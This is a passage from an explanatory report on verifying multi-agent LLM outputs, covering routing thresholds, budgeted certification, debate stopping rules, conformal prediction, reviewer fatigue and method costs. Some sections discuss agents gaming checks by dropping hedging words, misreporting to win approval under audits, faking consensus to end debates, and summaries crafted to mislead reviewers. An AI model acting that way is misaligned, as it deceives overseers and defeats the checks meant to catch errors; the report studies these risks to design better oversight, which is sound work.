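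| MBPP, Qwen3-8B | 54.6% | 61.0% | 66.1% |
| MBPP, Llama 3 8B | 63.8% | 68.6% | 83.7% |
| MBPP, GPT-4o-mini | 52.7% | 54.5% | 61.0% |
| MATH, Qwen3-8B | 24.6% | 38.4% | 30.8% |
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 60.8% | 77.4% | 75.8% |

With GPT-4o-mini, a single threshold was hardly better than choosing at random. A rule that adjusted its weights after every outcome did not reliably beat the fixed threshold. Using a separate threshold for each group of outputs helped on MBPP but hurt on MATH. Yang therefore proposes a preliminary test on labelled outputs. The system uses separate thresholds only if the groups differ enough and the separate thresholds do at least as well as a single one on that sample. In a reanalysis, this kept most of the gains on MBPP and avoided the losses on MATH.

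A higher hit rate does not necessarily mean that the system finds more errors. Yang's breakdown for Qwen3-8B on MBPP implies that both rules found about 64 errors. The separate thresholds used about 101 checks instead of 107, but more of those checks were expensive. Using separate thresholds therefore reduced the number of checks on right answers, but it may not have saved any money. The models are small or old, and Yang added noise to the signals and labels, so the effect sizes may differ elsewhere.

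In the drug report, a confidence of 80 percent might mean a 5 percent chance of error for a date but a 30 percent chance for a dose. The team should measure how well each signal predicts errors within each kind of claim before ranking doses and dates on one scale.

### Certifying as many answers as the budget allows

A team can also use its budget to certify good answers instead of searching for bad ones. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) proposes an algorithm for this called BMA-GAI. Each answer has to meet several criteria, such as correct arithmetic and sound logic. Each criterion has its own verifier, which has a known price per call and may give the same answer different scores on repeated calls. The algorithm certifies an answer only when it has enough evidence that the answer's average score on every criterion is above a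 set threshold.

After some initial exploration, it estimates what it would cost to finish certifying each answer. For each criterion, the estimate is roughly

2c / (s − t)²

where c is the price of a call, s the average score and t the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5 and a price of one, an average score of 0.9 gives an estimate of 12.5, while 0.6 gives 200. The algorithm adds up the estimates for each answer and works on one that looks cheap to finish. Within that answer, it calls the verifier whose criterion is furthest from having enough evidence. When the money runs out, it leaves the remaining answers uncertified without declaring them wrong.

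Xue and colleagues prove that, with a probability the team chooses in advance, every certified answer has average scores above the thresholds. They also prove that, as the permitted chance of a mistake approaches zero, no equally reliable method can certify more answers, except at certain borderline budgets.

For 100 answers and three criteria, with at most a 2 percent chance of any wrong certification, the guarantee's formula requires 171 calls per criterion even if every call gives a perfect score. A formula designed for yes-or-no verdicts would need perhaps a quarter as many, which is still a lot for one claim.

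It also applies to the verifiers' scores, not to whether the answers are correct. In a test on 100 school mathematics questions, Qwen3-8B wrote the answers. One verifier only checked that there was a readable final answer. The other two had Qwen3-8B solve the question again, one of them once and the other five times. If the model consistently makes the same mistake, more calls only increase the algorithm's confidence in a wrong answer. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that certified answers can be wrong, but when they checked them against the correct answers, BMA-GAI still certified more right answers than methods that spread the budget evenly or ignored prices.

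### Checking where lines of reasoning diverge

When several agents each take many steps to reach an answer, a verifier can concentrate on the steps where they differ. *Co-Sight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. The system first removes steps that break known constraints, such as a calculation with mismatched units. It then labels any statement that enough agents share as an "anchor" and treats it as verified in later checks. The verifier uses its limited budget to check the remaining conflicts, and the system builds the final answer from the anchors and the results of those checks.

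Suppose three agents each calculate a dose in ten steps and differ only on how to adjust it for kidney disease. The verifier has to settle that one step instead of checking all thirty. The amount of checking therefore depends on the number of disagreements, not the length of the reasoning.

The danger is that an anchor may be wrong. If all three agents took the starting dose from the same outdated page, the system would treat that figure as verified and never check it. Co-Sight's agents are copies of one model with different amounts of randomness, which makes shared mistakes more likely. The system records where its facts came from and compares new results with them, which may catch some of these errors. Zhang and colleagues report 84.4 percent on GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 35.5 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. These scores are for the complete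 system and don't measure how many anchors were wrong.

According to Krishnamaneni and Kurni, AgentAuditor, from *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, compares the evidence at the points where the agents' reasoning diverges. This could help a minority with better evidence prevail, but like Co-Sight, it works only when the agents disagree.

When several outputs depend on the same claim, checking that claim can prevent more loss than checking any one of the outputs. Krishnamaneni and Kurni describe CAVEAT, a method from a 2026 preprint by Guo, Jin and colleagues, as allocating verifier calls according to the dependencies among claims and the correlations among judgments. Suppose three doses are calculated from one figure for the dose per kilogram, and an error in any dose would cost $5,000. The shared figure has a 5 percent chance of being wrong,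 and each calculation adds a 2 percent chance of its own. With a verifier that catches 80 percent of errors, checking the shared figure prevents 0.05 × 0.8 × $15,000 = $600 of expected losses, while checking one of the final doses prevents about $276.

The result of one check also changes the value of the others. Suppose the verifier still rejects 10 percent of correct figures. If it accepts the shared figure, a check on one of the final doses is then worth only about $125. A system that ranked all its checks once at the start would overvalue the later ones.

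### Random spot checks

The random audit suggested earlier for the lowest-stakes tier can also estimate how often accepted outputs in general are wrong. The team can sample some groups more heavily than others as long as it divides the number of errors found in each group by the fraction it checked. If it checks 2 percent of accepted dates and finds three errors, it should estimate about 150 errors among all accepted dates. If it checks 20 percent of accepted doses and finds one error, it should estimate about five, although an estimate based on a single error is very rough.

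Krishnamaneni and Kurni recommend sampling across all vote margins, with trusted labels, to measure how often both the majority and the verifier err. The labels have to come from ground truth or a much better check. In their model, 100 unanimous votes would contain about 10 errors in the 80 percent case and 24 in the severe one. From a sample of that size, a team could usually tell whether unanimous votes should be near the front of the queue.

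Random checks can also deter agents from exploiting a predictable rule, because an agent can't avoid a random check by changing its wording. For example, if training rewards accepted outputs and hedging words trigger a debate, an agent may learn to leave out the hedging without becoming more accurate.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, set out the incentives in a simple model. An agent gains V if a misleading report leads to acceptance and pays a penalty P if an audit exposes it. If D is the chance of detection, misreporting does not pay when

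D · (V + P) ≥ V + C(honest) − C(misleading)

where C is the cost of producing each kind of report. Bańka and Chudziak print the two costs the other way round, but this version follows from their payoffs. If the costs are equal, D has to be at least V / (V + P). For example, if a team audits 10 percent of outputs and each audit exposes 80 percent of misleading reports, D is 8 percent, and the penalty has to be at least 11.5 times the gain.

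One experiment tested the idea with two GPT-4.1 agents, a trader that proposed deals and a risk manager that approved or rejected them. Some traders submitted only the deal, while others added structured claims about its purpose and risk that the risk manager could audit. Without these claims, the risk manager approved at most about 9 percent of borderline deals, although all of those deals complied with the rules. With the claims, it approved more than 96 percent of them, and fewer than 1 percent of approved deals broke the rules.

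They then varied the incentives while auditing 30 percent of proposals. The table's last column shows the chance of detection the inequality requires if both kinds of report cost the same.

| Incentives | Gain (V) | Penalty (P) | Approved deals that broke the rules | Audits failed | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 0.2% | 20% | 33% |
| High temptation | 2 | 1 | 0.4% | 20% | 67% |
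| Strict punishment | 1 | 4 | 0.0% | 17% | 20% |

Bańka and Chudziak's results don't establish their conclusion that audits deterred deception. With 30 percent of proposals audited, the chance of detection can't exceed 30 percent, so traders should have gained by misreporting under the baseline and high-temptation incentives. Yet few bad deals got through. In the earlier test, bad approvals were also below 1 percent when there were no audits. The traders may have had little tendency to deceive, or the risk manager's other rules may have stopped them.

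The results for lighter audits have a similar problem. When each audit checked one of the four claims at random, 0.6 percent of approved deals broke the rules, compared with 1.0 percent when it checked all four. But none of the one-claim audits failed, while 26 percent of the full audits did. If the faults lay in single claims, at least 6.5 percent of the one-claim audits should have failed. Perhaps the faults appeared only when the audit compared two claims, in which case checking one claim would never find them.

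The experiment supports requiring checkable claims more strongly than it supports any particular audit rate. Audits also deter an agent only if it has something to lose. An agent that starts each task with no memory, and whose training never reflects audit results, has no reason to change its behaviour unless its instructions describe the penalty and it acts on them. Random checks still measure such an agent's error rate, but the team has to make the corrections itself.

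## When to stop checking, and when to ask a person

A router picks the first check for an output. After the verdict, the system can accept the output, reject it, run another check or escalate it to a person. The earlier calculation of the value of a second or third check assumed that every verifier accepted the claim. But verdicts are often mixed, so the system needs a rule for cases such as one objection followed by two acceptances.

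### Wald's sequential test

In 1945 the statistician Abraham Wald published such a rule, the sequential probability ratio test. It compares two hypotheses, here that a claim is right and that it is wrong. With the verifiers from the earlier weighted vote, an acceptance is 4.5 times as likely if the claim is right, and a rejection is 8 times as likely if it is wrong. The test keeps a running total of the logarithms of these ratios, so each acceptance adds ln 4.5, or 1.50, and each rejection subtracts ln 8, or 2.08.

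The total starts at zero, and the system keeps buying checks while it stays between two boundaries:

upper boundary = ln((1 − β) / α)

lower boundary = ln(β / (1 − α))

Here α is the largest share of wrong claims the team is willing to accept, and β is the largest share of right claims it is willing to reject. The system accepts the claim at the upper boundary and rejects it at the lower one, unless the report needs the claim, in which case the system sends it to a person.

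The acceptable rates of false accepts (α) and false rejects (β) depend on what each error costs (L and R, respectively). If a share p of claims is wrong, false accepts cost an average of p·α·L per claim, and false rejects cost (1 − p)·β·R. Suppose 5 percent of claims are wrong and the team wants to lose at most 25 cents per claim to false accepts. If an error in the price of a pack would cost $50, α can be at most 10 percent. For the maximum dose, where an error would cost $5,000, α can be at most 0.1 percent. A false reject costs $1 in both cases, so β can be 5 percent.

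| | Price of a pack | Maximum dose |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an error (L) | $50 | $5,000 |
| Upper boundary | 2.25 | 6.86 |
| Lower boundary | −2.89 | −2.99 |
| Acceptances in a row needed to accept | 2 | 5 |
| Rejections in a row needed to reject | 2 | 2 |
| Average checks on a right claim | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| Average checks on a wrong claim | 2.8 | 3.1 |

If the verdicts are accept, reject, accept and accept, the running total is 1.50, then −0.58, 0.93 and 2.43. The system accepts the pack price after the fourth verdict, but the dose needs three more acceptances. Making the stakes 100 times higher raises the upper boundary by only ln 100, or about 4.6, which is roughly what three acceptances add to the total.

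With these boundaries, the test accepts about 0.06 percent of wrong doses and rejects about 1.7 percent of right ones. Both rates are below their targets because the total usually overshoots a boundary. The earlier strict panel of three would accept 0.8 percent of wrong doses and reject 27 percent of right ones. The sequential test does better because an objection leads to more checks instead of immediate rejection, although it uses about twice as many verdicts on a right dose.

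All this assumes that the verifiers have no shared blind spot.

### Using the test to end a debate

In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Morandi (2026) used Wald's test to decide when to end a debate. After each round, a judge model scores from 0 to 1 how closely the agents' positions agree. The test compares this score with scores from earlier debates that ended in right and wrong answers, and adds the result to a running total. The debate stops when the total reaches either of two boundaries, or after eight rounds.

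The agents were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.6 was also the judge. Morandi attempted 200 questions from each of two tests and calibrated the scores on another 40 from each.

| Procedure | GSM8K accuracy | Model calls | MMLU accuracy | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 3 | 94.4% | 3 |
| Five rounds of debate | 99.0% | 15 | 93.8% | 15 |
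| Debate ended by Wald's test | 97.0% | 4.1 | 94.2% | 32 |

On GSM8K math problems, the test ended 98 percent of debates after one round and used about a quarter as many calls as five rounds of debate. A plain vote used even fewer calls and was at least as accurate. None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant, so the experiment shows that the test can end unnecessary debates but doesn't show that it improves answers.

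On MMLU, 99.5 percent of debates ran to the eight-round limit. In calibration debates, the judge's average score was 0.95 when the final answer was wrong and 0.93 when it was right. The score was therefore almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, and the test's total barely changed. The test didn't stop early on this weak evidence, but it cost twice as much as running a fixed five rounds. A team can avoid this by comparing the judge's scores for right and wrong answers before it uses the test.

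The calibration may be fragile. At 99 percent accuracy, 40 GSM8K questions would usually include at most one debate with a wrong answer, so the test was calibrated on very little evidence of what wrong debates look like. In one debate, a perfect score from the judge added 267 to a total that only had to reach 2.94. In practice, the rule was close to "stop if the judge sees complete agreement", which would also immediately accept a shared mistake.

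Debate rounds aren't independent either, because agents read one another's answers. Morandi simulated the effect of this dependence with a target of 5 percent for each kind of error. The error rates were about 1.5 and 1.7 percent with independent rounds, and 6.5 and 7.2 percent with a correlation of 0.6 between successive rounds. The higher rates are only moderately above the target, but the simulation also assumed an informative judge. It predicted an average of 2.4 rounds on MMLU, while the real debates averaged 8.

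### Stopping when the verdicts settle

In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) stop a debate when further rounds no longer change the pattern of judgments. For each round, they count how many judges are right on each item and fit a statistical model to the counts. The model mixes two groups of outcomes, since judges may do well on some items and badly on others. They then measure the change from the previous round with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the gap is small enough, the debate stops.

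Hu and colleagues report higher accuracy than majority voting with a moderate amount of computation. However, their model counts correct decisions, which a team can't observe for a new claim without an answer key. The team could use old questions with known answers to find out how many rounds are usually enough, or track how the votes split instead.

Wald's test measures the evidence that an answer is right, while stability detection identifies when more discussion stops making a difference. Verdicts can settle because the agents have found the truth, because they share a misconception, or because the minority has given in. In Shu's experiment, described earlier, the judges became almost unanimous while their accuracy barely changed. Hu and colleagues prove that debate beats an initial vote, but only under assumptions that include at least one agent starting from the right understanding of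 the task. If none does, the debate can be stable and still wrong. Stability is a good reason to stop the debate, but a claim that would do serious harm if wrong still needs another kind of check before anyone acts on it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a system's probabilities into a shortlist that contains the right answer at a chosen rate. Suppose a team has 99 old questions with known answers and wants the shortlist to include the right answer at least 95 percent of the time. The team records the probability the system gave each right answer and sorts these from highest to lowest. The 95th value becomes the cutoff. If it is 0.12, the shortlist for a new question includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.12.

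For a new dose, the system might assign a probability of 0.80 to 40 milligrams, 0.15 to 80 milligrams and 0.05 to 20 milligrams. Only 40 and 80 meet the cutoff, so the shortlist has two answers and the system asks a person. If only one answer had met the cutoff, the system would have used it, and if none had, the question would have gone to a full review. The 95 percent guarantee holds even if the system's probabilities are inaccurate, but only if the old and new questions are exchangeable, which roughly means that they come from the same mix.

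In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used this method to withhold action after a debate. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The system averaged the agents' stated probabilities after each of four rounds. The researchers set the cutoffs using half of the 8,312 questions and tested them on the other half.

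The agents ended up agreeing unanimously on a wrong answer for 586 of the 4,158 test questions. With a 95 percent target, the shortlist had more than one answer in 81.9 percent of these cases, so the system would have withheld action. It would also have withheld action on 31.9 percent of the 3,434 unanimous correct answers.

| Subject | Unanimous wrong answers | Withheld | Unanimous right answers | Withheld |
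|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 11.4% | 631 | 0.6% |
| Physics | 58 | 70.7% | 570 | 8.4% |
| Engineering | 83 | 88.0% | 375 | 41.1% |
| Law | 162 | 97.5% | 344 | 95.9% |
| All eight subjects | 586 | 81.9% | 3,434 | 31.9% |

In total, the system would have stopped about 480 wrong answers and 1,095 right ones. If a person reviewed them all for $20 each and made no mistakes, each error caught would cost about $66. That would be a low price for catching a wrong dose but far too high for catching a wrong approval year. About 4 percent of the unanimous answers that still went through would be wrong, compared with 15 percent without the method.

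The average obscures opposite extremes in law and mathematics. In law, the system escalated nearly everything, so it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. In mathematics, it caught only 4 of 35 errors. The agents were right about 94 percent of the time in mathematics, so the system could nearly meet its 95 percent target by acting on every answer.

A stricter target doesn't solve this. When Wang and colleagues set a 99 percent coverage target, shortlists often grew toward all ten options as the debate went on. The agents had become so confident in some wrong answers that they gave the right ones almost no probability, so the cutoff had to fall far enough to include those right answers.

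A much simpler rule, acting only when the leading answer had a probability of at least 0.95, worked about as well. It would have withheld 79.4 percent of the unanimous wrong answers and 26.8 percent of the right ones. Conformal prediction adds the guarantee and a shortlist for the reviewer. The guarantee holds for a round chosen in advance, but not for a system that acts as soon as its shortlist shrinks to one answer. The 81.9 percent applies to the final round, and such a system might act on a wrong answer before then.

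### Setting an error budget in advance

The same group proposed a rule that can act after any round. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, start from the total share of cases in which the team will tolerate a wrong action. They divide this budget into three parts:

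budget = chance that the calibration misleads + remaining chance of error + allowance for lost information

The last part of the error budget is needed because the method summarizes each debate with two numbers, the probability of the leading answer and its lead over the next one. Wang and colleagues set the first part at 3 percent and the last at 2 percent. With a total budget of 15 percent, that leaves 10 percent for the remaining chance of error, so the system acts only if it can show that an answer is at least 90 percent likely to be right.

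To do this, it finds the k most similar debates in its records and calculates the share that were right. It then subtracts a margin for the differences between those debates and the new one, and another for chance:

√(ln(12 / 0.03) / 2k)

The 12 comes from trying three values of k in each of four rounds. The largest k was 512, which gives a margin of 7.6 percentage points, so the bound would be 92.4 percent even if all 512 similar debates had been right. That is too low for the dose, which needs a 99.6 percent chance of being right before the team can skip a $20 human review. Even if every similar debate were right, this formula would need about 187,000 of them to reach 99.6 percent, while a formula designed for yes-or-no outcomes would need about 1,500.

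| Test | Errors if the system always acts | Error budget | Answers acted on | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 8% | 33% | 84.4% | 96.4% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 5% | 22% | 75.5% | 97.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 16% | 38% | 71.1% | 93.9% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 28% | 77% | 53.3% | 82.5% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 24% | 31% | 27.9% | 88.9% |
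| MuSR (long reasoning problems) | 34% | 76% | 9.0% | 70.3% |

The method picked out answers that were more accurate than average, and it acted on few of the MuSR answers, where it had little data and many errors. But a system with no safeguards, acting on every answer, would also have kept its error rate below every budget. Wang and colleagues report that the method used only 9 to 12 percent of its budget on the four largest tests. This mostly reflects how they set the budgets, which they chose so that the method would use at most 10 percent of each one when run on training data.

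On those four tests, a tuned confidence threshold came within 0.4 points of the method's accuracy while acting on about the same share of answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and say the method's advantage is that a team can set and audit its rule before deployment. That helps an organization that has to justify its rule to a regulator, but it doesn't improve the answers.

### Keeping the error rate low on a changing stream

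A guarantee based on old questions weakens if the model keeps changing. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a hospital that updates its own model every week. Its contract allows at most 5 percent of released answers to fail an automatic check of doses and guideline citations. That limit must hold at all times, not just on average over a year.

Their method tests 15 confidence thresholds at once. Each threshold has a running product that starts at 1, and every answer that would be released under that threshold multiplies it by

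1 − λ · (F − m)

where F is 1 if the answer fails the check and 0 if it passes, m is the permitted failure rate, and λ is the size of a bet that the threshold is safe. With a limit of 5 percent and the largest bet the method allows, a pass raises the product by 2.6 percent and a failure halves it. One failure takes 27 passes to make up. If the threshold is unsafe, the product has at most a probability δ of ever reaching 1/δ, however often the team looks. The system uses the most permissive threshold that has reached its required value, and releases nothing if none has.

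The method kept the failure rate within the limit in all 480 replays of eight specialist tests and all 100 replays with models that were being updated. The limits in the main comparison were mostly around 20 percent, much looser than the hospital's. On medical exam questions, for example, the system released 39 percent of answers, and 11 percent of those failed. The theorem also allows the failure rate to exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks as the system releases more answers, so its protection is weakest at the start.

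Khosravi and Huo also ordered the questions in ways designed to make the system fail. None of the 160 streams exceeded the limit, but in 9 of the 16 settings the system released nothing, which is safe but leaves all the work to people.

Most teams can check only a fraction of their outputs. Khosravi and Huo prove that the guarantee still holds if the system picks outputs to check at random with known probabilities and weights each checked output by one divided by its probability. Certifying a threshold can then take longer by up to the same factor. If it takes 500 outputs when the system checks them all, it may take 5,000 when the system checks a tenth. The system still makes about 500 checks, but the team has to wait longer before it can release outputs automatically.

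### What the guarantees leave out

A cutoff can become invalid when the kind of task changes. If a team calibrates its system on adult doses and then uses it for children's doses, the old and new questions aren't exchangeable, and the promised 95 percent may not hold. Khosravi and Huo allow for gradual change, but their guarantee then depends on a limit on how fast performance can worsen between restarts of the test.

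Averages can also hide rare, expensive errors. In the earlier mix of 20 doses and 980 approval years, a system could get every dose wrong and every year right. It would be right 98 percent of the time and meet a 95 percent target, but its errors would cost $100,000. The team should therefore calibrate doses separately. To produce a shortlist that includes the right dose 99.6 percent of the time, the team would need at least 249 doses with known answers. With fewer, the method has to keep every option on the shortlist.

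None of these experiments includes text written to deceive the system. Khosravi and Huo's difficult streams reorder ordinary questions, and their guarantee covers only failures that the automatic check detects. Morandi warns that an agent could make a wrong answer look like consensus and end the debate early, but does not test this. The fixed rules for the most dangerous outputs should therefore apply regardless of the confidence score.

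### People as imperfect verifiers

The earlier calculations assumed that a person charges $20 and never makes a mistake. If the person catches only half of the wrong doses, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of error exceeds 0.8 percent, up from 0.4 percent, and some errors remain.

The person's accuracy may also depend on how much the system escalates. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents produce more than their overseers can review. Overseers begin to trust the output too readily, approve repeated requests by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before a failure reveals it.

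*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that escalates more can be less safe. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are wrong. If the system escalates the 100 most suspicious claims, which include 35 of the errors, a fresh reviewer who catches 90 percent of those errors stops about 32. If it escalates all 1,000, a tired reviewer who catches only half of the errors stops 25. These figures are invented, but they show why a team needs to know how reviewers' accuracy changes with workload before it lowers its threshold for asking a person.

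There is little direct evidence on how well people supervise current agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that nearly all the oversight research it uses predates agents that work on long tasks. It also points out that a human approval step proves little by itself, because the person may see too little, arrive too late or lack the authority to stop the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often. Fewer manual approvals therefore don't necessarily mean people have stopped paying attention.

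A team can watch for fatigue by tracking how often reviewers disagree with the agents, a measure proposed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). A falling rate may mean that reviewers are tired, but it may also mean that the agents have improved. Adding a few known errors to the queue would help show which. The paper also recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, having them regularly do the work without AI, and not letting people grant approvals they benefit from.

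### What an escalated item should contain

A reviewer is more likely to check a claim properly if checking takes little effort. For the dose, the system should supply the figure, the patient group and the relevant passage from the current prescribing information, with a link to the full document. A summary written by the agents isn't enough, because it can repeat their mistake. The Singapore Consensus also cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to mislead reviewers.

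Morandi proposes a four-part report for cases where agents disagree: the smallest claim in dispute, which agents took each side and how their positions changed, what information would settle the matter, and who or what should handle it next. This could reduce a long transcript to one question, such as whether a 40-milligram limit applies to patients with kidney disease. The report should also include the agents' verdicts from before they talked.

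A conformal shortlist can save the reviewer time but may leave out the right answer, so the form should let the reviewer enter a different dose, ask for more evidence or stop the work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes similar options on commercial platforms. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, can ask for a simple confirmation or hand control to a person who can change the details of an action.

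The item should also state what will happen if the claim is wrong, whether anyone can undo the consequences, and when the decision is due. The system should wait for an explicit answer and record it along with the evidence the reviewer saw. If the deadline passes without an answer, the dose should stay out of the report.

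## Reliability and cost of the methods compared

A team choosing a check for the maximum dose needs to know how agreement, panels, debate and human review compare on the same task at the same cost. Most experiments test only one or two of these methods, and many leave out part of the cost.

### What a fair comparison needs

For a fair comparison, the methods have to judge the same outputs. Liu and colleagues' system used debate only for questions on which the models had disagreed. Answers reached after debate were right much less often than answers on which two models agreed at once, but this difference doesn't show that debate is a worse method, since the two groups of answers were to different questions.

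A fair comparison also gives each method the same amount of compute. Three agents that debate for three rounds write nine messages, so they should be compared with nine separate attempts and a vote, or with one agent that can think nine times as long. The total should include the compute used to generate attempts as well as to check them. Choosing the best of ten drafts may take little compute, but all ten drafts still have to be generated.

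The comparison should include the best single model available. A panel can beat its average member and still lose to its best one, as happened in the test on Colombian law.

False accepts and false rejects should be reported separately. On 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, the verifier from the earlier examples makes 10 false accepts and 95 false rejects, so it is 89.5 percent accurate. A program that accepts every claim is 95 percent accurate. But if all the claims are doses, the program's mistakes cost $250,000 and the verifier's cost about $50,000, so ranking the two by accuracy puts the more costly one first.

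### One agent with the same thinking budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, compared single agents with teams on questions that require combining several facts, holding the number of reasoning tokens constant. Single agents consistently matched or beat teams. Tran and Kiela conclude that many reported advantages of teams on such questions come from extra computation and the way models use long inputs, not from dividing the work.

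They support this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose a worker reads three drug trials and passes a half-page note to a writing agent. The writing agent can't learn anything about the trials that the note leaves out. In symbols, if X is the right answer, Y the trials and Z a note written only from Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Each handover can lose information but can't add any, while a single agent with all three trials in front of it loses nothing.

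The argument assumes that the single agent perfectly uses everything it reads. Real models overlook details in long inputs, and Tran and Kiela predict that teams become competitive when this happens or when the teams use more compute. That may be why the teams in Kim and colleagues' study did so well on financial tasks, where workers could research separate questions.

The theorem, like Aksu's result on verifiers that share their evidence, is a reason to doubt the value of adding agents that reason over the same text, but not the value of looking things up.

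### Choosing among ten attempts

*VERIHARNESS* (Zhang, Han et al., 2026) compared several ways of choosing among the same ten attempts at a long task. The tasks came from five benchmarks of professional work, such as writing a legal memo, building a financial spreadsheet or changing code. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 each made ten attempts at every task. Each model then verified its own attempts without access to the reference answers.

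VeriHarness, the paper's own system, lets the verifier open the source files and run calculations. It also supplies 18 written "skills", such as how to compare the formulas in two workbooks or which mistakes tend to appear in every draft of a memo. Two copies of the model then work separately. The disagreement resolver looks for evidence to settle claims on which the attempts differ, and the consensus challenger tries to disprove claims that all ten attempts share. A third copy reads both sets of findings, picks the best attempt and corrects it.

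In one example, the task is to report a company's revenue from its final financial report. Two attempts give 100 million, taken from a draft, and a third gives 120 million, taken from the final report. The resolver finds that the final report replaced the draft, so 120 million is right. All three attempts give the figure in dollars, so the resolver has no disagreement about the currency to resolve, but the challenger finds that the figure should be in euros.

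The table shows the gain over a single attempt, in points averaged over the five benchmarks, and the cost of checking one task.

| Method | Gain, Gemini 3.5 Flash | Cost per task | Gain, Claude Opus 4.8 | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0.3 | – | 0.8 | about $8 |
| Best of ten, chosen by one judge | 0.1 | – | 1.0 | about $8 |
| Pairwise tournament | 1.9 | more than $1.44 | 1.7 | about $16 |
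| LLM-as-a-Verifier | 2.3 | about $14 | 1.6 | about $8 |
| VeriHarness, selection only | 4.4 | $1.44 | 4.1 | $3.92 |
| VeriHarness, selection and correction | 6.2 | about $4 | 6.4 | about $12 |

In the tournament, a judge repeatedly compares two attempts and the winner advances. LLM-as-a-Verifier splits the task into criteria and compares the attempts in pairs on each one. Zhang and colleagues state exact dollar costs only for VeriHarness's selection step. The other amounts follow from the ratios they give, and they estimated the costs of majority voting and the single judge rather than measuring them.

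Majority voting takes a lot of compute here because the outputs are long. A program can count votes on a multiple-choice question with almost no compute, but a model has to read all of ten legal memos to find the one most consistent with the rest.

VeriHarness is cheap partly because providers discount repeated input. Its calls repeatedly read the same files, so 86 to 91 percent of the text it reads qualifies. Without the discount, selection would cost $5.40 with Flash and $13.06 with Opus. The Opus figure is well above the estimate for majority voting, although VeriHarness would still have the larger gain.

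Even the best method missed most of the possible improvement. Always picking the best of the ten attempts would have gained 15.5 points with Flash and 13.5 with Opus. VeriHarness's selection step achieved less than a third of that gain, and majority voting achieved 2 percent of it with Flash and 6 percent with Opus.

Access to the files explains only part of VeriHarness's lead. A verifier with the same files and tools, but without the skills or the division into two roles, gained 2.2 points with Flash and 2.0 with Opus, about half as much as VeriHarness. The software around the model also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues ran VeriHarness's instructions inside Claude Code, the selection gain with Opus fell from 4.1 to 2.1 points.

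Some of VeriHarness's leads on individual benchmarks are also small. On a set of spreadsheet tasks, its selection with Flash scored 31.5 and the simpler verifier scored 30.9, but VeriHarness's score had a standard deviation of 2.4 between runs. Its lead on all five benchmarks with both models is more convincing than any one of these differences.

### Errors that all ten attempts share

Zhang and colleagues also graded 1,692 separate claims from Opus's attempts at banking, law and consulting tasks. All ten attempts agreed on 917 of them, and 34 percent of those were wrong. On the other 775, the most common answer was right 47 percent of the time, but at least one attempt had the right answer for 74 percent.

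A perfect chooser could therefore have corrected about 209 claims that a vote got wrong, but not the roughly 312 errors that all ten attempts shared or the about 200 disputed claims on which every attempt was wrong. Fixing those requires a verifier that can find an answer none of the attempts gave.

On these tasks, the challenger never rejected a claim that all ten attempts got right. With Opus, the average score rose from 49.6 to 52.6 with the challenger alone, to 54.3 with the resolver alone, and to 56.1 with both.

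Many shared errors still survived. In about 70 percent of those cases, the challenger had checked a correct intermediate result, while the error was in a later step. For example, all ten attempts might read the right dose per kilogram but multiply it by the wrong body weight. A challenger that looks up the dose per kilogram will confirm it and may never check the multiplication. Zhang and colleagues observe that the challenger tends to stop where the attempts stopped. Their breakdown covers only surviving errors, so it doesn't give the share that the challenger caught.

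Better instructions can help with this. In a further experiment, Opus read its past failures and the grader's verdicts, then rewrote the skills. On held-out tasks, the rewritten skills scored 6.8 points higher than the human-written ones on one benchmark and 3.7 points higher on another. One new instruction was not to treat a recalculation as confirmation just because it matches the attempts. But Opus learned this from graded examples, so a team would need its own labelled failures. The test tasks also came from the same benchmarks as the training tasks.

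### Where the money goes

The checking costs above exclude the cost of generating the ten attempts, which is probably far higher. Zhang and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts, or nearly $4 each on average across both models, so ten attempts cost close to $40 per task. Checking them costs about $3 for selection alone and about $8 for selection and correction together, also averaged over the two models.

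The full method costs about twelve times as much as a single $4 attempt and scores about six points higher. That could be well worth paying for a legal memo but not for a routine summary. The experiment also didn't test one agent working alone with the budget of ten attempts, so it doesn't resolve the question Tran and Kiela raise.

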